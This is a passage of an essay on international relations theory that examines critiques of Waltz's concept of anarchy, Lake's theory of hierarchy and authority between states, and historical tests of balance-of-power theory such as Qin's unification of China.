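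Historians have also questioned the debate's vocabulary. Elizabeth A. R. Brown attacked the concept of feudalism in 1974, and in *Heteronomy*, Latham and Churchill (2019) complain that international relations scholars, including Teschke, still rely on it without mentioning the controversy. *The History of the Idea of Lehnswesen* (2017) denies that "feudalism" and its equivalents in other languages describe anything coherent in medieval law, politics and society. *International Identities in the 13th Century Latin Christendom* replaces "international relations" with "inter-lordly relations", because the people conducting them belonged to an elite and did not act for organised states. Ruggie's account of the fief is therefore probably too tidy, but his argument can still hold, since it needs only the overlapping claims of men like Henry, John and their French overlords, which are well documented.

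### Ranks without a government

Ruggie wanted to restore something that Waltz had removed from the definition of structure, whereas Jack Donnelly would remove anarchy from it. In *Rethinking Political Structures* (2009), Donnelly argues that Waltz wrongly treats anarchy and hierarchy as opposites. They describe different things, since anarchy means that there is no government and hierarchy means that some units rank above others. We therefore can't infer how a system's members rank from the fact that it has no government.

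Differences of rank can include legal rights, such as the veto held by permanent members of the UN Security Council, as well as wealth or prestige. Waltz would answer that such rights merely reflect power, since the seats went to the main victors of 1945. But rank and power can diverge widely. The Chinese Nationalist government kept China's permanent seat until 1971, although from 1949 it governed little more than Taiwan. In 1955 it used the veto to keep Mongolia out of the UN, which Taiwan's own capabilities could hardly explain. A realist could fairly reply that the seat lasted because the United States supported it, and that Mongolia's UN membership was not a question of survival. Even so, the Nationalist government had a legal right to block decisions, which dozens of stronger states lacked.

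In *The Elements of the Structures of International Systems* (2012), Donnelly compares three kinds of order that have no government. One is the simple forager band, a few dozen people who live by hunting and gathering. Nobody has a right to command, and there are no police. Members share large kills, and people who fall out can usually go and live with relatives in another band. Donnelly argues that such societies fit Waltz's model of anarchy perfectly but lack the effects Waltz attributes to it. They do not go to war, worry about who gains more or balance against the strongest hunter. Nor do they have a security dilemma, in which one party's defensive preparations frighten another into preparing too.

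Another form of anarchy is the state of nature that Thomas Hobbes described in *Leviathan* (1651). Its inhabitants are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. They have no shared customs to rely on, and each has reason to strike first. Balancing against the strongest makes little sense, since nobody is much stronger than anyone else and the danger comes from all sides.

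Donnelly's third case is a system of great powers. Its members are few and unequal, and they are much harder to destroy than Hobbes's individuals, who can be killed in their sleep. They exchange ambassadors, sign treaties and often claim special rights over smaller states. They can also identify the strongest among them and combine against it, which Hobbes's individuals could not easily do.

All three cases lack a government, but the first has sharing, the second general fear and the third balancing. Something else must explain the differences, and Donnelly looks to ranks, norms, institutions and what the members can do to one another. The foragers are a particular problem for Waltz because they have no ruler and want to survive, which are his two stated conditions for balancing, yet they do not balance.

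Bands of thirty people may not be a fair test of a theory about states. They are also more violent than they sound. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded 22 killings over several decades among the Ju/'hoansi, a small population in the Kalahari. But most of these killings came from personal quarrels and feuds, not wars or arms races, so they give Waltz little support. His earlier book, *Man, the State and War* (1959), offers a better defence. It calls anarchy a permissive cause, meaning that wars happen because nothing prevents them. Anarchy then matters most where groups already have reasons to fight. On this weaker reading, Donnelly's foragers are consistent with Waltz's theory, since they have little occasion for war in the first place. But it also means that anarchy alone predicts very little, which is most of what Donnelly wanted to establish.

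### Types of differentiation

If anarchy does not show how units are arranged, theorists need other terms to describe the arrangement. Buzan and Albert (2010), in *Differentiation*, take their terms from anthropology and sociology. In segmentary differentiation the parts are equal and do the same things, like the clans of a people without a chief. In stratificatory differentiation some parts rank above others, as in an aristocracy or an empire. Functional differentiation divides a society by kinds of activity, such as law, science and trade, each with its own institutions. Most large societies contain all three, and it matters which one dominates. Buzan and Albert regard the present international system as mainly segmentary, with a good deal of the other two.

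They argue that Waltz reduced functional differentiation to the functions of government. His contrast between anarchy and hierarchy is therefore one between segmentary and stratificatory systems, and it leaves out functional differentiation in the sociologists' sense. Suppose a Korean shipyard and a Greek shipowner take a contract dispute to arbitrators in London. The arbitrators do a specialised job for people in several countries, but this does not rank Britain above Greece or Korea. Waltz's two categories have no place for such arrangements, of which there are a great many.

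Buzan and Albert also object to Waltz's use of Durkheim, who thought that shared beliefs held simple, segmentary societies together. To rely on Durkheim, they argue, Waltz must accept that states form a society and not just a system of interacting units. He must also accept that growing contact among states will eventually turn them into specialised parts of a larger whole.

Waltz had already answered the point about growing contact in his exchange with Ruggie. Durkheim wrote that business across frontiers does not abolish them, because people who only trade with one another do not live a common life. The point about shared beliefs is harder to answer from Durkheim, but Waltz doesn't really need Durkheim, because comparing states with firms in a market would support the same theory. Waltz can also reply that he set out to explain politics, not the whole of human society, and that arbitrators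 in London may matter a great deal without affecting who goes to war. That reply works only as long as states do not divide up political tasks such as defence and taxation, and for more than two centuries some very powerful political units did not fit that pattern.

### Company-states

A company-state was a trading company that also governed and fought wars. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman give the fullest account of them in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). The best known is the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600. It had shareholders and a board of directors, and paid dividends. It also had its own courts and forts, and a 1661 charter allowed it to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, one of the richest provinces in the world. By the early nineteenth century it had an army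 of roughly 200,000 men, larger than most European states had.

The East India Company was hard to place in any single hierarchy. It was a corporation subject to Parliament in London, but in India it long presented itself as a servant of the Mughal emperor. It struck coins in his name until 1835, decades after he had lost all real power. To rulers such as the Marathas, it was another dangerous neighbour. It also took over tasks its neighbours had once performed themselves. Under a 1798 treaty, for example, the ruler of Hyderabad paid for Company troops to defend him and gave up control of his foreign relations.

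By Waltz's reasoning, competition should have made such mixed units scarce. In *International Order in Diversity* (2015), Phillips and Sharman explain why this did not happen for a long time in the Indian Ocean. The Mughals and other large Asian empires mostly wanted land and the taxes it yielded, while the Europeans mostly wanted control of trade at sea, so the two sides could coexist without either having to imitate the other. When the Company abandoned coexistence and went to war with the Mughals in the 1680s, it lost badly and had to ask for pardon.

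Waltz could reasonably reply that the East India Company became more like an ordinary government as it conquered territory. But his mechanism does not explain this change, because better-organised rivals did not force the Company out of trade. British merchants resented its monopoly, and British politicians came to think that a company should not govern an empire. It stopped trading after an act of Parliament in 1833, and the Crown took over its rule in India in 1858, after a rebellion by the Company's own soldiers and subjects. By then it had lasted 258 years, longer than most of today's states have existed.

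Waltz never denied that non-state actors exist or that some are influential. But on page 95 of *Theory of International Politics*, he writes that a theory that denies states their central role will be needed only if non-state actors come to rival or surpass the great powers, "not just a few of the minor ones". He saw no sign of this in 1979, and he offered to bet that even Uganda would outlast companies such as Ford and IBM.

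The condition is sensible but demanding. An AI company, for instance, would have to be comparable in power to the United States or China, and being richer than Belgium would not be enough. The East India Company probably met the condition within India, where it defeated the Marathas, the strongest power in the subcontinent, between 1803 and 1818. It did not meet the condition in Europe, because Parliament could regulate the Company and eventually abolished it. With this condition, Waltz can defend a theory of Europe's great powers fairly well but can say little about eighteenth-century India. The condition also makes the central place of states depend on how power is distributed at a given time, so anarchy alone does not guarantee it.

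### Waltz's defence of two types

Waltz anticipated much of this criticism. On pages 114 to 116 he agrees that all societies mix anarchy and hierarchy, but he denies that a mixture is a third type. His example of a borderline case is China from the 1920s to the 1940s, which was nominally one country but looked more like several states side by side. It was hard to classify, but the two existing categories were enough to describe the difficulty. He says more categories would describe societies better, but the aim of a theory is to explain, and a new concept should be added only for matters that existing concepts do not cover.

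The alternatives to anarchy give this defence some force. Duck of Minerva's *After Anarchy?* (2025) reviews three candidates to replace it as the field's basic concept. One is hierarchy, defined broadly enough to include race, class and gender. Philip Cerny proposes heterarchy, a world of partial hierarchies that overlap and compete across borders, and expects "durable disorder". Justin Rosenberg proposes multiplicity, the fact that many societies exist at once, and expects continued change as societies interact. These expectations are plausible, but it is hard to think of events that would count against them, whereas Waltz's prediction that states will balance could be shown to be wrong.

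Waltz's defence therefore answers critics who think any element of hierarchy in international politics refutes his theory. It works less well against Ruggie, because medieval Europe was not obviously a mixture of anarchy and hierarchy. Henry II was supreme in one place and a subordinate in another, with claims that overlapped those of his lord. That is different from living partly under a government and partly without one, and neither "anarchy" nor "hierarchy" describes it very well. The defence also doesn't help against Donnelly, whose three orders all belong to the same one of Waltz's two types but behave differently.

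In this defence, Waltz also concedes more than he seems to have noticed. He explains that firms compete in a market without a ruler but can specialise because the state around them keeps the peace. The smaller setting changes how they behave, even though the larger system has a different ordering principle. The same reasoning should apply to a hierarchy within anarchy. If a strong state reliably protects a weaker one and the weaker accepts its direction, the weaker can specialise too, as Hyderabad did, even though the world around them has no government.

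Waltz answers that hierarchic elements limit sovereignty only in ways that "the anarchy of the larger system" strongly conditions (pp. 115–116). No court can make a protector keep its promise, and a prudent client will take this into account. But some states can still have authority over others, and we need evidence about those particular states, beyond the classification of the whole system, to know how much. The same is true of a state with decisive AI superiority. If it could coerce everyone but nobody accepted its right to command, the world would still be anarchic in Waltz's sense, though other states might not experience it as anarchy.

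## The argument that some states hold authority over others

David Lake argues that some states rule others, at least in part. He developed this argument between a 1996 article on the costs of controlling allies and *Indirect Rule* (2024), a book about politics inside client states. He did not always mean quite the same thing by "hierarchy", which causes some trouble in cases such as East Germany.

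### From the whole system to pairs of states

The argument starts from the fallacy of division. No state has authority over all the others, but it does not follow that no state has authority over any other. The United Nations has 193 members, which make 18,528 pairs. If one member commanded 191 of the others and a single state stayed free, one state would have authority over another in 191 of those pairs, yet there would still be no ruler over everyone.

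Waltz may not be guilty of this fallacy, since he asserts the stronger statement outright: among states, "none is entitled to command; none is required to obey" (p. 88). Lake's *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* (2003) points out that Waltz later allows for mixed cases and protects his theory by applying it only to the great powers. The fallacy of division therefore doesn't refute Waltz, but it does mean that anyone who calls the relation between, say, India and Bhutan anarchic has to show this from the relation itself and cannot infer it from the absence of a world government.

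Lake classifies relations between states by which state makes the final decisions, including on matters that no agreement addresses. Suppose two states have promised to defend each other's territory, and one of them is attacked in a distant colony that the treaty doesn't mention. In an alliance, each state decides for itself whether it has to fight, while in a more hierarchical relationship the dominant state decides for both.

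Lake ranks security relations by how much authority the dominant state holds over the subordinate. Allies keep the right to make all their own decisions. In a sphere of influence, the subordinate state may not cooperate militarily with outsiders, as the United States insisted in Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine. A protectorate gives the dominant state control of its foreign affairs. In an informal empire, the dominant state also decides domestic questions that bear on security, although the subordinate still sends ambassadors and signs treaties. In a formal empire, the subordinate loses nearly all its authority, along with its standing as a state.

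Economic relations vary similarly, from ordinary trade to a full union in which another government or a common body sets a country's economic policy. A country that adopts another's currency, as Ecuador did with the US dollar in 2000, falls in between. A state can be more subordinate to another in one area than in the other. Lake thinks Saudi Arabia, for example, was fairly subordinate to the United States in security after the 1991 Gulf War but hardly at all in economics. Other scholars define hierarchy more broadly to include rank and status, as Zarakol explains in *Theorising Hierarchies*. *Beyond Anarchy* (2018), however, argues that only hierarchies of governance challenge the view that states exist under anarchy.

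### Authority without law

Lake's *Rightful Rules* argues for a relational conception of authority, in which a governor provides a political order that a community values and the community complies with the governor's rules in return. It rejects the formal-legal conception as unsuited to international politics. On that conception, which is how people usually think of authority, a judge may send someone to prison because a law set up the court and gave the judge that power. If authority came only from law, states could hardly have any over one another, because no higher law makes one state another's superior.

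Not all authority can come from law, since somebody needed authority to make the first laws. Wikisum's *Lake: Hierarchy in International Relations*, graduate students' notes on a 2004 draft, mentions the "big man" of early societies. He gained followers because they benefited from following him, and legal office came later.

Between states, the dominant state mainly offers protection. It may also settle disputes among its subordinates or keep sea routes open. In return, a subordinate state accepts limits, such as not allying with the protector's enemies or not starting wars that the protector would have to finish. The subordinate has to value the order it gets more than the freedom it gives up.

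Suppose Brenn spends 40 units a year on its own defence, and would need to spend only 15 under Aldmar's protection. In return it would hand over decisions that it values at 20, so it would gain 5 a year by accepting. But Aldmar might abuse its position, for example by seizing Brenn's ports, which would cost Brenn another 50. Brenn should accept only if the chance of abuse in any year is below 10 percent.

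The strength that makes Aldmar useful as a protector also makes it dangerous. A promise not to abuse that strength isn't enough, so Aldmar needs to make abuse difficult or damaging for itself, perhaps by giving its clients a say in decisions or by acting only through coalitions. The stronger Aldmar is, the harder it is to do this convincingly, and a state with decisive AI superiority would find it harder still. Zarakol values this line of research because it explains why a state without rivals might restrain itself, which balance-of-power theory could not.

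One of Lake's examples is Saudi Arabia's conduct in 1990 and 1991. The United States decided whether to negotiate with Iraq, how to fight and when to begin, and then informed its partners. Lake argues that the Saudis would accept this only within a multinational coalition that could restrain the Americans. That may be right, but the coalition also spread the costs of the war, as Lake says. American combat forces also stayed in Saudi Arabia until 2003, long after most of the coalition had left, which suggests that the Saudis did not depend on the coalition as much as his argument requires.

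A more basic problem with the bargain is that it explains why a state would benefit from complying, but not why it would be obliged to. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) separates three reasons for following a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that one ought to follow it, which it calls legitimacy. A patient who follows a doctor's advice does so out of self-interest and can stop at any time without wronging the doctor. Lake's bargain looks at first like a relationship of this kind.

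Lake's best answer is that authority involves a community of subordinates, so even if one disobeys, the others accept the dominant state's right to punish it. Suppose ten states rely on Aldmar for protection and one of them opens its harbours to Aldmar's enemy. The other nine are now less safe, so they will probably want Aldmar to punish the offender, and may well think the punishment is deserved. This argument works less well for a single pair of states, because there are no other subordinates to approve the punishment, and mutual benefit by itself looks more like trade than authority.

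### The costs of alliance and control

A strong state does not always want authority over its partners, because ruling them takes resources. In his 1996 article, Lake asked why the United States sought security in Europe after 1945 through an alliance while the Soviet Union built an informal empire, even though the two great powers were in broadly similar positions.

Lake took his method from the economics of the firm, according to Wikisum's summary, *Lake: Anarchy, Hierarchy, and the Variety of International Relations*. A carmaker that needs brakes can buy them as needed, sign a long-term contract with a supplier, or buy the supplier. No contract covers everything that might happen, so the main benefit of owning the supplier is the right to decide whatever a contract would leave open. States have a similar range of choices, and Lake thinks two costs determine which they choose.

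A dominant state weighs two costs when deciding how tightly to control a partner. The first is the expected cost of opportunism, which is the chance that the partner will misbehave multiplied by the damage if it does. The partner may do less than its share, start a war and drag the dominant state in, desert when needed, or demand better terms once the dominant state depends on it. Tighter control makes this less likely but raises the second cost, governance, since the dominant state must watch more, offer more in return for consent, and use force where it can't get consent. It should choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost.

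In an invented example, a partner has a 30 percent chance of misbehaving in an alliance, 15 percent in a protectorate and 5 percent in an informal empire. The governance costs of these arrangements are 1, 3 and 8 respectively.

| Arrangement | Total cost if misbehaviour does 10 of damage | Total cost if it does 40 | Total cost if it does 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 4 | 13 | 25 |
| Protectorate | 4.5 | 9 | 15 |
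| Informal empire | 8.5 | 10 | 12 |

A state's best choice shifts from an alliance to a protectorate, and then to an informal empire, as it stands to lose more from its partner's bad behaviour. The choice would shift the same way if governing the partner took fewer resources.

Lake's account of 1945 follows this pattern. Western Europe needed the United States too much to desert it, so the Americans had little to fear from a loose arrangement. Ruling the region from across an ocean would have been expensive, and the Americans would have had to start by turning on their own allies. The Soviet Union had already done much of the work of establishing control, because its army had occupied Eastern Europe while fighting Germany. It also took considerable resources out of the region until 1956. It had good reason to expect disloyalty, since most of its new partners feared it more than they feared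 the West.

Finland is a useful further case because it faced the same dominant state in the same period. The Soviet Union fought Finland twice between 1939 and 1944 and won both times with heavy losses, but did not occupy it. A 1948 treaty obliged Finland to resist if Germany or its allies attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Finland avoided offending Moscow in foreign policy but kept its elections and its market economy. This outcome fits Lake's theory, since the Finns had shown that they would be hard to govern. It also fits the idea that Finland mattered less to the Soviets than Poland, which lies on the direct road from Germany to Moscow. Lake's theory includes both factors, and both would have made direct rule less likely, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

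Lake recognised that the costs are hard to measure, that governments act on their estimates of them, and that historians can see only the arrangement a government chose, not the costs of those it rejected. He therefore offered the comparison of 1945 as an illustration rather than a test.

The 1996 theory also treats control by force as one way of running a hierarchy. In his 2003 article, Lake does not count restrictions that rest entirely on coercion as authoritative, but he still lists Soviet rule in Eastern Europe as an example of hierarchy. Both claims can be true only if someone in Eastern Europe accepted Soviet commands as binding.

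### Divided interests inside the subordinate state

*Indirect Rule* (2024) examines politics within the subordinate state, which Lake had mostly treated as a single decision-maker. In his account, the dominant state allies with a group inside the client state whose goals are already roughly its own. It helps this group hold power, and the group adopts the policies the dominant state prefers. Lake expects this arrangement where the dominant state has valuable assets at risk that it could not easily use elsewhere, and where governance costs are low.

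Nicaragua in 1912 shows how such an arrangement can work. President Adolfo Díaz, a Conservative who had been friendly to American business, faced a revolt and asked the United States for help. Marines landed and defeated the rebels. About a hundred stayed in the capital until 1925 to guard the American legation, which was enough to warn Díaz's opponents that the United States would intervene against another revolt.

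Díaz gained a great deal from this, but the opposition Liberals did not. Benjamin Fordham, a political scientist who reviewed the book, explains that indirect rule produces hostility because it leaves the opposing faction worse off. It can also become a burden for the dominant state, which has to keep its friends in office and may be drawn into their quarrels. Fordham finds the mechanism persuasive but adds that Lake's cases, from the Caribbean, Western Europe and the Arab Middle East, suggest other processes were also involved.

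This changes what it means for a state to benefit from subordination. In Lake's earlier bargain, Brenn weighs the order it receives against the freedom it loses. If Brenn has two parties, one may receive most of the order while the other loses most of the freedom, and only the party in office agrees to the bargain. Aldmar might then have real authority over Brenn's government while most of Brenn's people regard Aldmar as an occupier.

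### East Germany and the Soviet Union

Wendt and Friedheim's *Hierarchy under anarchy* (1995) treats the relationship between the Soviet Union and East Germany as an informal empire, in which two states recognise each other as equals in law but one dominates the other. East Germany existed from 1949 to 1990 in the former Soviet zone of occupied Germany. It had embassies, an army and, from 1973, a seat at the United Nations. It also had several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers on its territory.

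Wendt and Friedheim think two common assumptions make such empires hard to see. Materialists assume there can be no authority between sovereign states, so they attribute any obedience to power. Rationalists assume each state's interests are its own, so they don't ask whether the dominant state helped form those interests. Wendt and Friedheim propose instead that authority across borders can shape a subordinate state's identity and interests, and conclude that the Soviet-East German relationship supports this.

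The proposal goes further than Lake's bargain, in which Brenn knows what it wants before it meets Aldmar. East Germany did not exist before the Soviet Union occupied its territory. Its first real leader, Walter Ulbricht, had spent the war in Moscow and flew back to Germany in April 1945 to help set up a new administration. In August 1989, Otto Reinhold, a ruling-party theorist, asked what reason a capitalist East Germany would have to exist next to a capitalist West Germany. A Polish communist could imagine Poland without communism, but East Germany's leaders had much more trouble imagining their own country without it. They therefore wanted the Soviet connection for reasons the connection itself had created.

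In June 1953, Moscow changed East German policy by instructing the party's leaders, but it used force to subdue the population. Early that month, Soviet leaders summoned Ulbricht and told him to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to relax his policies generally. He disliked the order, but the party announced the change within about ten days. It kept an unpopular increase in work quotas, however, and strikes spread across the country. On 17 June, Soviet tanks put them down, and dozens of people died.

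Even the leaders' obedience can be explained in more than one way. In 1984, Ulbricht's successor, Erich Honecker, planned an official visit to West Germany, but he called it off when the Soviet leadership objected. He had wanted to go, so the two governments did not simply happen to agree. Honecker was a lifelong communist who had spent about ten years in Nazi custody, and he may well have believed that Moscow was entitled to lead the movement. He may also have feared the consequences of refusing, since he owed his position partly to Soviet approval and knew what had happened to the reformers in Prague in 1968.

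Honecker's conduct a few years later makes it harder to believe that he sincerely accepted Moscow's right to lead. When Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms, Honecker's government declined to copy them, and in November 1988 it stopped the distribution of *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine. But Gorbachev had told the Eastern European leaders to run their own affairs, so Honecker was not disobeying an order. He may have been loyal all along to an older Soviet doctrine that Moscow had abandoned.

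In the autumn of 1989, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks during the mass demonstrations in East Germany, and the ruling party lost control of the country within weeks. In March 1990, voters gave a large majority to parties that wanted unification with West Germany. If the Soviet Union ever had authority in East Germany, only a few thousand officials accepted it, and nearly everyone else obeyed only because of force.

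### Telling authority from coercion

An observer can identify authority only when a subordinate obeys an unwelcome order. Lake measures the strength of authority by how far a command can depart from what the subordinate wants before the subordinate stops complying voluntarily. Suppose Brenn wants its young men to serve six months in its army. If Aldmar asks for six months, Brenn's agreement is not evidence of authority. If Aldmar asks for twelve and Brenn complies willingly, Aldmar's authority covers a difference of at least six months. If Aldmar then asks for twenty-four and Brenn refuses, its authority covers a difference of less than eighteen months.

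The main difficulty is telling whether a subordinate state complies willingly. Compliance when nobody is watching is good evidence, and would help to settle the case of Bhutan. The best other evidence is probably what the subordinate's ministers say in private. If they accept the other state's authority, they may discuss whether a particular order was within its rights, which they would have no reason to do if they were being blackmailed.

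Lake notes that someone with authority does not need to justify each command, much as a referee need not persuade the players that a rule is wise. A dominant state that must persuade its partners every time therefore has influence but not authority. Another clue is how much effort control takes. In the chapter version of their paper, Wendt and Friedheim observe that holding exclusive control by sheer force is typically harder than exercising a right that others recognise. The huge Soviet garrison in East Germany therefore counts against Soviet authority there, but only somewhat, because the troops were also there to fight NATO.

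The dominant state's language is weaker evidence of authority. In 2002, American officials began to say that Iraq was "defying" the United States, and some said the same of Germany when it opposed an attack on Iraq. Lake points out that only a subordinate can defy someone, as a child may defy a parent. The officials were therefore claiming authority over both countries, but neither country accepted the claim, so their words do not show that the United States had that authority.

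Even a careful observer may find no sign of authority where it works best, because a loyal subordinate may guess what the dominant state wants and do it unasked, or come to want it too. Lake concedes that authority often becomes visible only when someone challenges it, by which time it has already begun to break down. This is probably true, but if hierarchy theorists count quiet agreement as deep authority, no evidence could disprove their theory. Quiet agreement ought to count for neither side, which leaves them with the fewer cases where a subordinate disliked an order and the records show why it obeyed.

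Lake's main statistical evidence for authority between states can also be explained without it. In a 2007 article, he measured how subordinate many countries were in security and economic relations, and compared this with their military spending. States in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence as a share of national income, and he concluded that they were trading some sovereignty for protection. In related work he measured security hierarchy by American bases on a country's soil and the alliances it had without the United States, and economic hierarchy by exchange-rate links and dependence on trade. The result is consistent with such a bargain, but a realist would also expect a state with American troops on its territory to spend less, because it is safer and can leave the cost to someone else. Countries that faced little danger may also have been more willing to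 accept a protector. Bases and trade are also evidence of dependence rather than authority.

### Whether authority is only capability

Waltz thought the search for authority between states was unnecessary because he believed that whatever authority appears among them is "barely once removed" from the capability on which it rests (p. 88). No agent stands above states to uphold one state's claims on another, so a protector keeps its authority only as long as it is strong. On this view, calling the relation authority adds nothing to what we could learn by counting ships and soldiers.

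Some cases support him. Albania broke with the Soviet Union in 1961, although it had fewer than two million people and was one of the poorest countries in Europe. It bordered no other Soviet ally, so an invasion would have been difficult. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet troops already in the country or just across its border crushed the attempt. What each state dared to do seems to match quite closely how much power the Soviet Union could use against it.

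The British Commonwealth in September 1939 is much harder for Waltz to explain. Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September. That evening, the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, told his country that Britain was at war and that "as a result, Australia is also at war". He made no separate declaration, because he did not think Australia needed one. Canada waited a week so that its parliament could vote. Ireland, which Britain still counted as a member of the Commonwealth, stayed neutral throughout the war.

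In 1939 Australia considered itself bound to follow Britain into the war and Ireland refused, the opposite of what their capabilities would suggest. Britain could most easily have coerced Ireland, which was next door and had fewer than 10,000 regular soldiers, and it badly wanted to use Irish ports against German submarines. It could hardly have forced Australia, on the far side of the world, to do anything.

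Waltz could reply that Australia feared Japan and depended on the Royal Navy. Both were true, and Australia's later behaviour seems to support him, since British authority there ended soon after British power in Asia did. Singapore, the base on which Britain's promise of protection rested, fell in February 1942. Within days, Churchill wanted to send an Australian division to Burma, but Australia's new prime minister, John Curtin, insisted that it come home. That October, Australia formally adopted the 1931 law that freed it from the British parliament.

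But at Singapore Britain lost the power to protect Australia, not the power to coerce it, which it had never really had. Lake's theory requires authority to rest on the capability to protect, since a state that cannot protect anyone has nothing to offer. Waltz's rejoinder is therefore correct if it means that authority depends on capability. But if it means that we can predict who will obey from capability alone, the Commonwealth in 1939 is a clear counterexample.

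Lake's account doesn't fully explain the case either. Ireland had much the same protection as Australia, since no German army could easily reach it without getting past the Royal Navy, and it gave up very little in return. The bargain can't explain why only Australia felt bound. The more obvious explanation is that most Australians thought of themselves as British, whereas Ireland had fought a war of independence against Britain less than twenty years earlier. This is closer to Wendt and Friedheim's view that authority depends on who a state's people and leaders take themselves to be.

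Waltz can also reply that none of these countries was a great power, and that a theory of great powers may ignore how small states come to obey large ones. Lake answers that the great powers did not ignore it. He argues that the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 did much to convince Washington that the Soviet Union was expansionist, and that looser Soviet control of Eastern Europe might have made the Cold War less intense. Lake admits that this is hard to evaluate, and the two superpowers would surely have been rivals anyway. Still, American leaders responded to how the Soviet Union ruled its neighbours as well as to how many divisions it had, and Waltz's definition of structure does not allow for that.

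## What the history of state systems shows about balance and domination

Waltz took most of his evidence from modern Europe and the Cold War, but he meant his theory to apply wherever independent units compete. In 1993 he wrote that hegemony leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of that history took place outside modern Europe, and for a long time few political scientists studied it closely.

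### A comparison of eight systems

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reported the first systematic attempt to test the theory across world history. Nine scholars, including a historian of Rome, examined eight cases that together cover more than 2,000 years. The full case studies appear in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

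They tested two claims. The claim about behaviour is that when a state threatens to dominate a whole system, the others usually arm or ally to stop it. The claim about outcomes is that, as a result, power in most systems is usually divided among two or more strong states.

The group left out modern Europe because scholars had developed balance-of-power theory to explain it. European evidence could therefore count against the theory but couldn't show that it held anywhere else. The present system wasn't useful evidence either, since nobody knew what it would look like in fifty years.

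| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BCE | The Greeks drove Persia back, then fought one another |
| Greek states and Rome | About 201–200 BCE | Rome entered and came to dominate |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | The kingdom of Magadha grew into the Maurya empire |
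| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered every rival |
| Roman expansion | The Roman Republic | Rome absorbed Italy and then the Mediterranean |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain conquered |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China ranked first for most of the period |

Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. They call a system hierarchic if a single state dominates most of it, even when some neighbours stay free, as the Parthians did on Rome's eastern border. Their use of "hierarchy" is looser than Lake's because it requires control but no right to command, so "domination" is a clearer word for it.

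Under their strict test, a state balances only if it acts to check the state that might come to dominate the whole system. If it joins that state against a local enemy, it counts as bandwagoning, whatever its leaders think they are doing. Although the repeated outcome of domination already counted against the theory, their study also tested whether states had at least tried to balance and failed.

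Some states have often joined forces against a stronger power. In 853 BCE, about a dozen kings, including Ahab of Israel, met the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria and seem to have stopped it. The coalition had broken up by the 830s, and a century later Assyria conquered most of the region piece by piece. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, there were hundreds of Greek cities. The monument to the victory lists only 31 that fought, but they were enough to defeat the invasion.

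Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that the evidence is inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance. Daniel Nexon reached a similar conclusion in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a review of their book and three others. He thinks the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive, but that a weak version might if it separated the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about how systems turn out. States may well feel pressure to balance, as the kings at Qarqar did, even in systems that end up as empires.

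### Qin and the Chinese states

Waltz cited ancient China in support of his theory. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, finds that the theory held there for about three centuries. The southern state of Chu pushed north, and a league led by Qi checked it in 656 BCE. Wei attacked its neighbours in the 350s and 340s, and Qi defeated it twice. Five states sought domination, one of them in two different eras, and all of them failed before Qin succeeded.

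Qin had been one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BCE its government carried out reforms, many borrowed from Wei. Officials chosen on merit replaced nobles, and a chain of administration ran from the court through counties and villages to individual households. The state gave land to all registered men, taxed nearly everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Soldiers who won battles could expect land, honours and servants, while deserters faced torture or death. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 after them.

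The other six states had good reason to unite, and diplomats of the time urged them to. But they formed only eight alliances in response to Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did no lasting damage. Qin won 47 of the wars it started. Meanwhile, the six kept attacking one another, which accounted for 27 of the 95 wars.

Qin's rivals also balanced against the wrong state. Until about 288 BCE, Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin. In 284 an alliance crushed Qi, as Waltz would expect, and so removed the state best able to resist Qin.

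Qin encouraged these divisions. In 312 BCE, when Chu and Qi were allies, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) if it would abandon Qi. Chu did, but Qin gave it only six *li*. Chu's furious king attacked Qin twice, without Qi's help, and lost another 600 *li*. In 247 a general from Wei led an allied army that defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and Wei's king dismissed him. Stories this neat may have been embellished, since most come from works compiled long afterwards. The counts of wars depend less on these details, and they show much the same disunity.

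It is hard to say how much of Qin's success came from trickery and how much from reform, but Hui gives reform more weight, and a comparison with Europe between 1495 and 1815 supports this. European rulers also lied and divided their enemies, but many of them hired mercenaries and paid for their wars by borrowing from bankers and selling public offices. This raised armies quickly but weakened the state later. Philip II of Spain had the silver of the Americas and still defaulted on his debts several times. Revolutionary France adopted methods more like Qin's when it introduced mass conscription in 1793, and under Napoleon it came closer to conquering the continent than earlier European powers had.

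On this account, Europe kept its many independent states partly because its would-be conquerors had poor finances. Balancing may deserve less credit than it usually gets.

Qin's empire collapsed in rebellion about fifteen years after its final victory, so its new subjects had evidently not accepted its rule. But the old balance did not return. The Han dynasty reunited the country by 202 BCE and governed it for most of the next four centuries.

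### Rome and the Greek states

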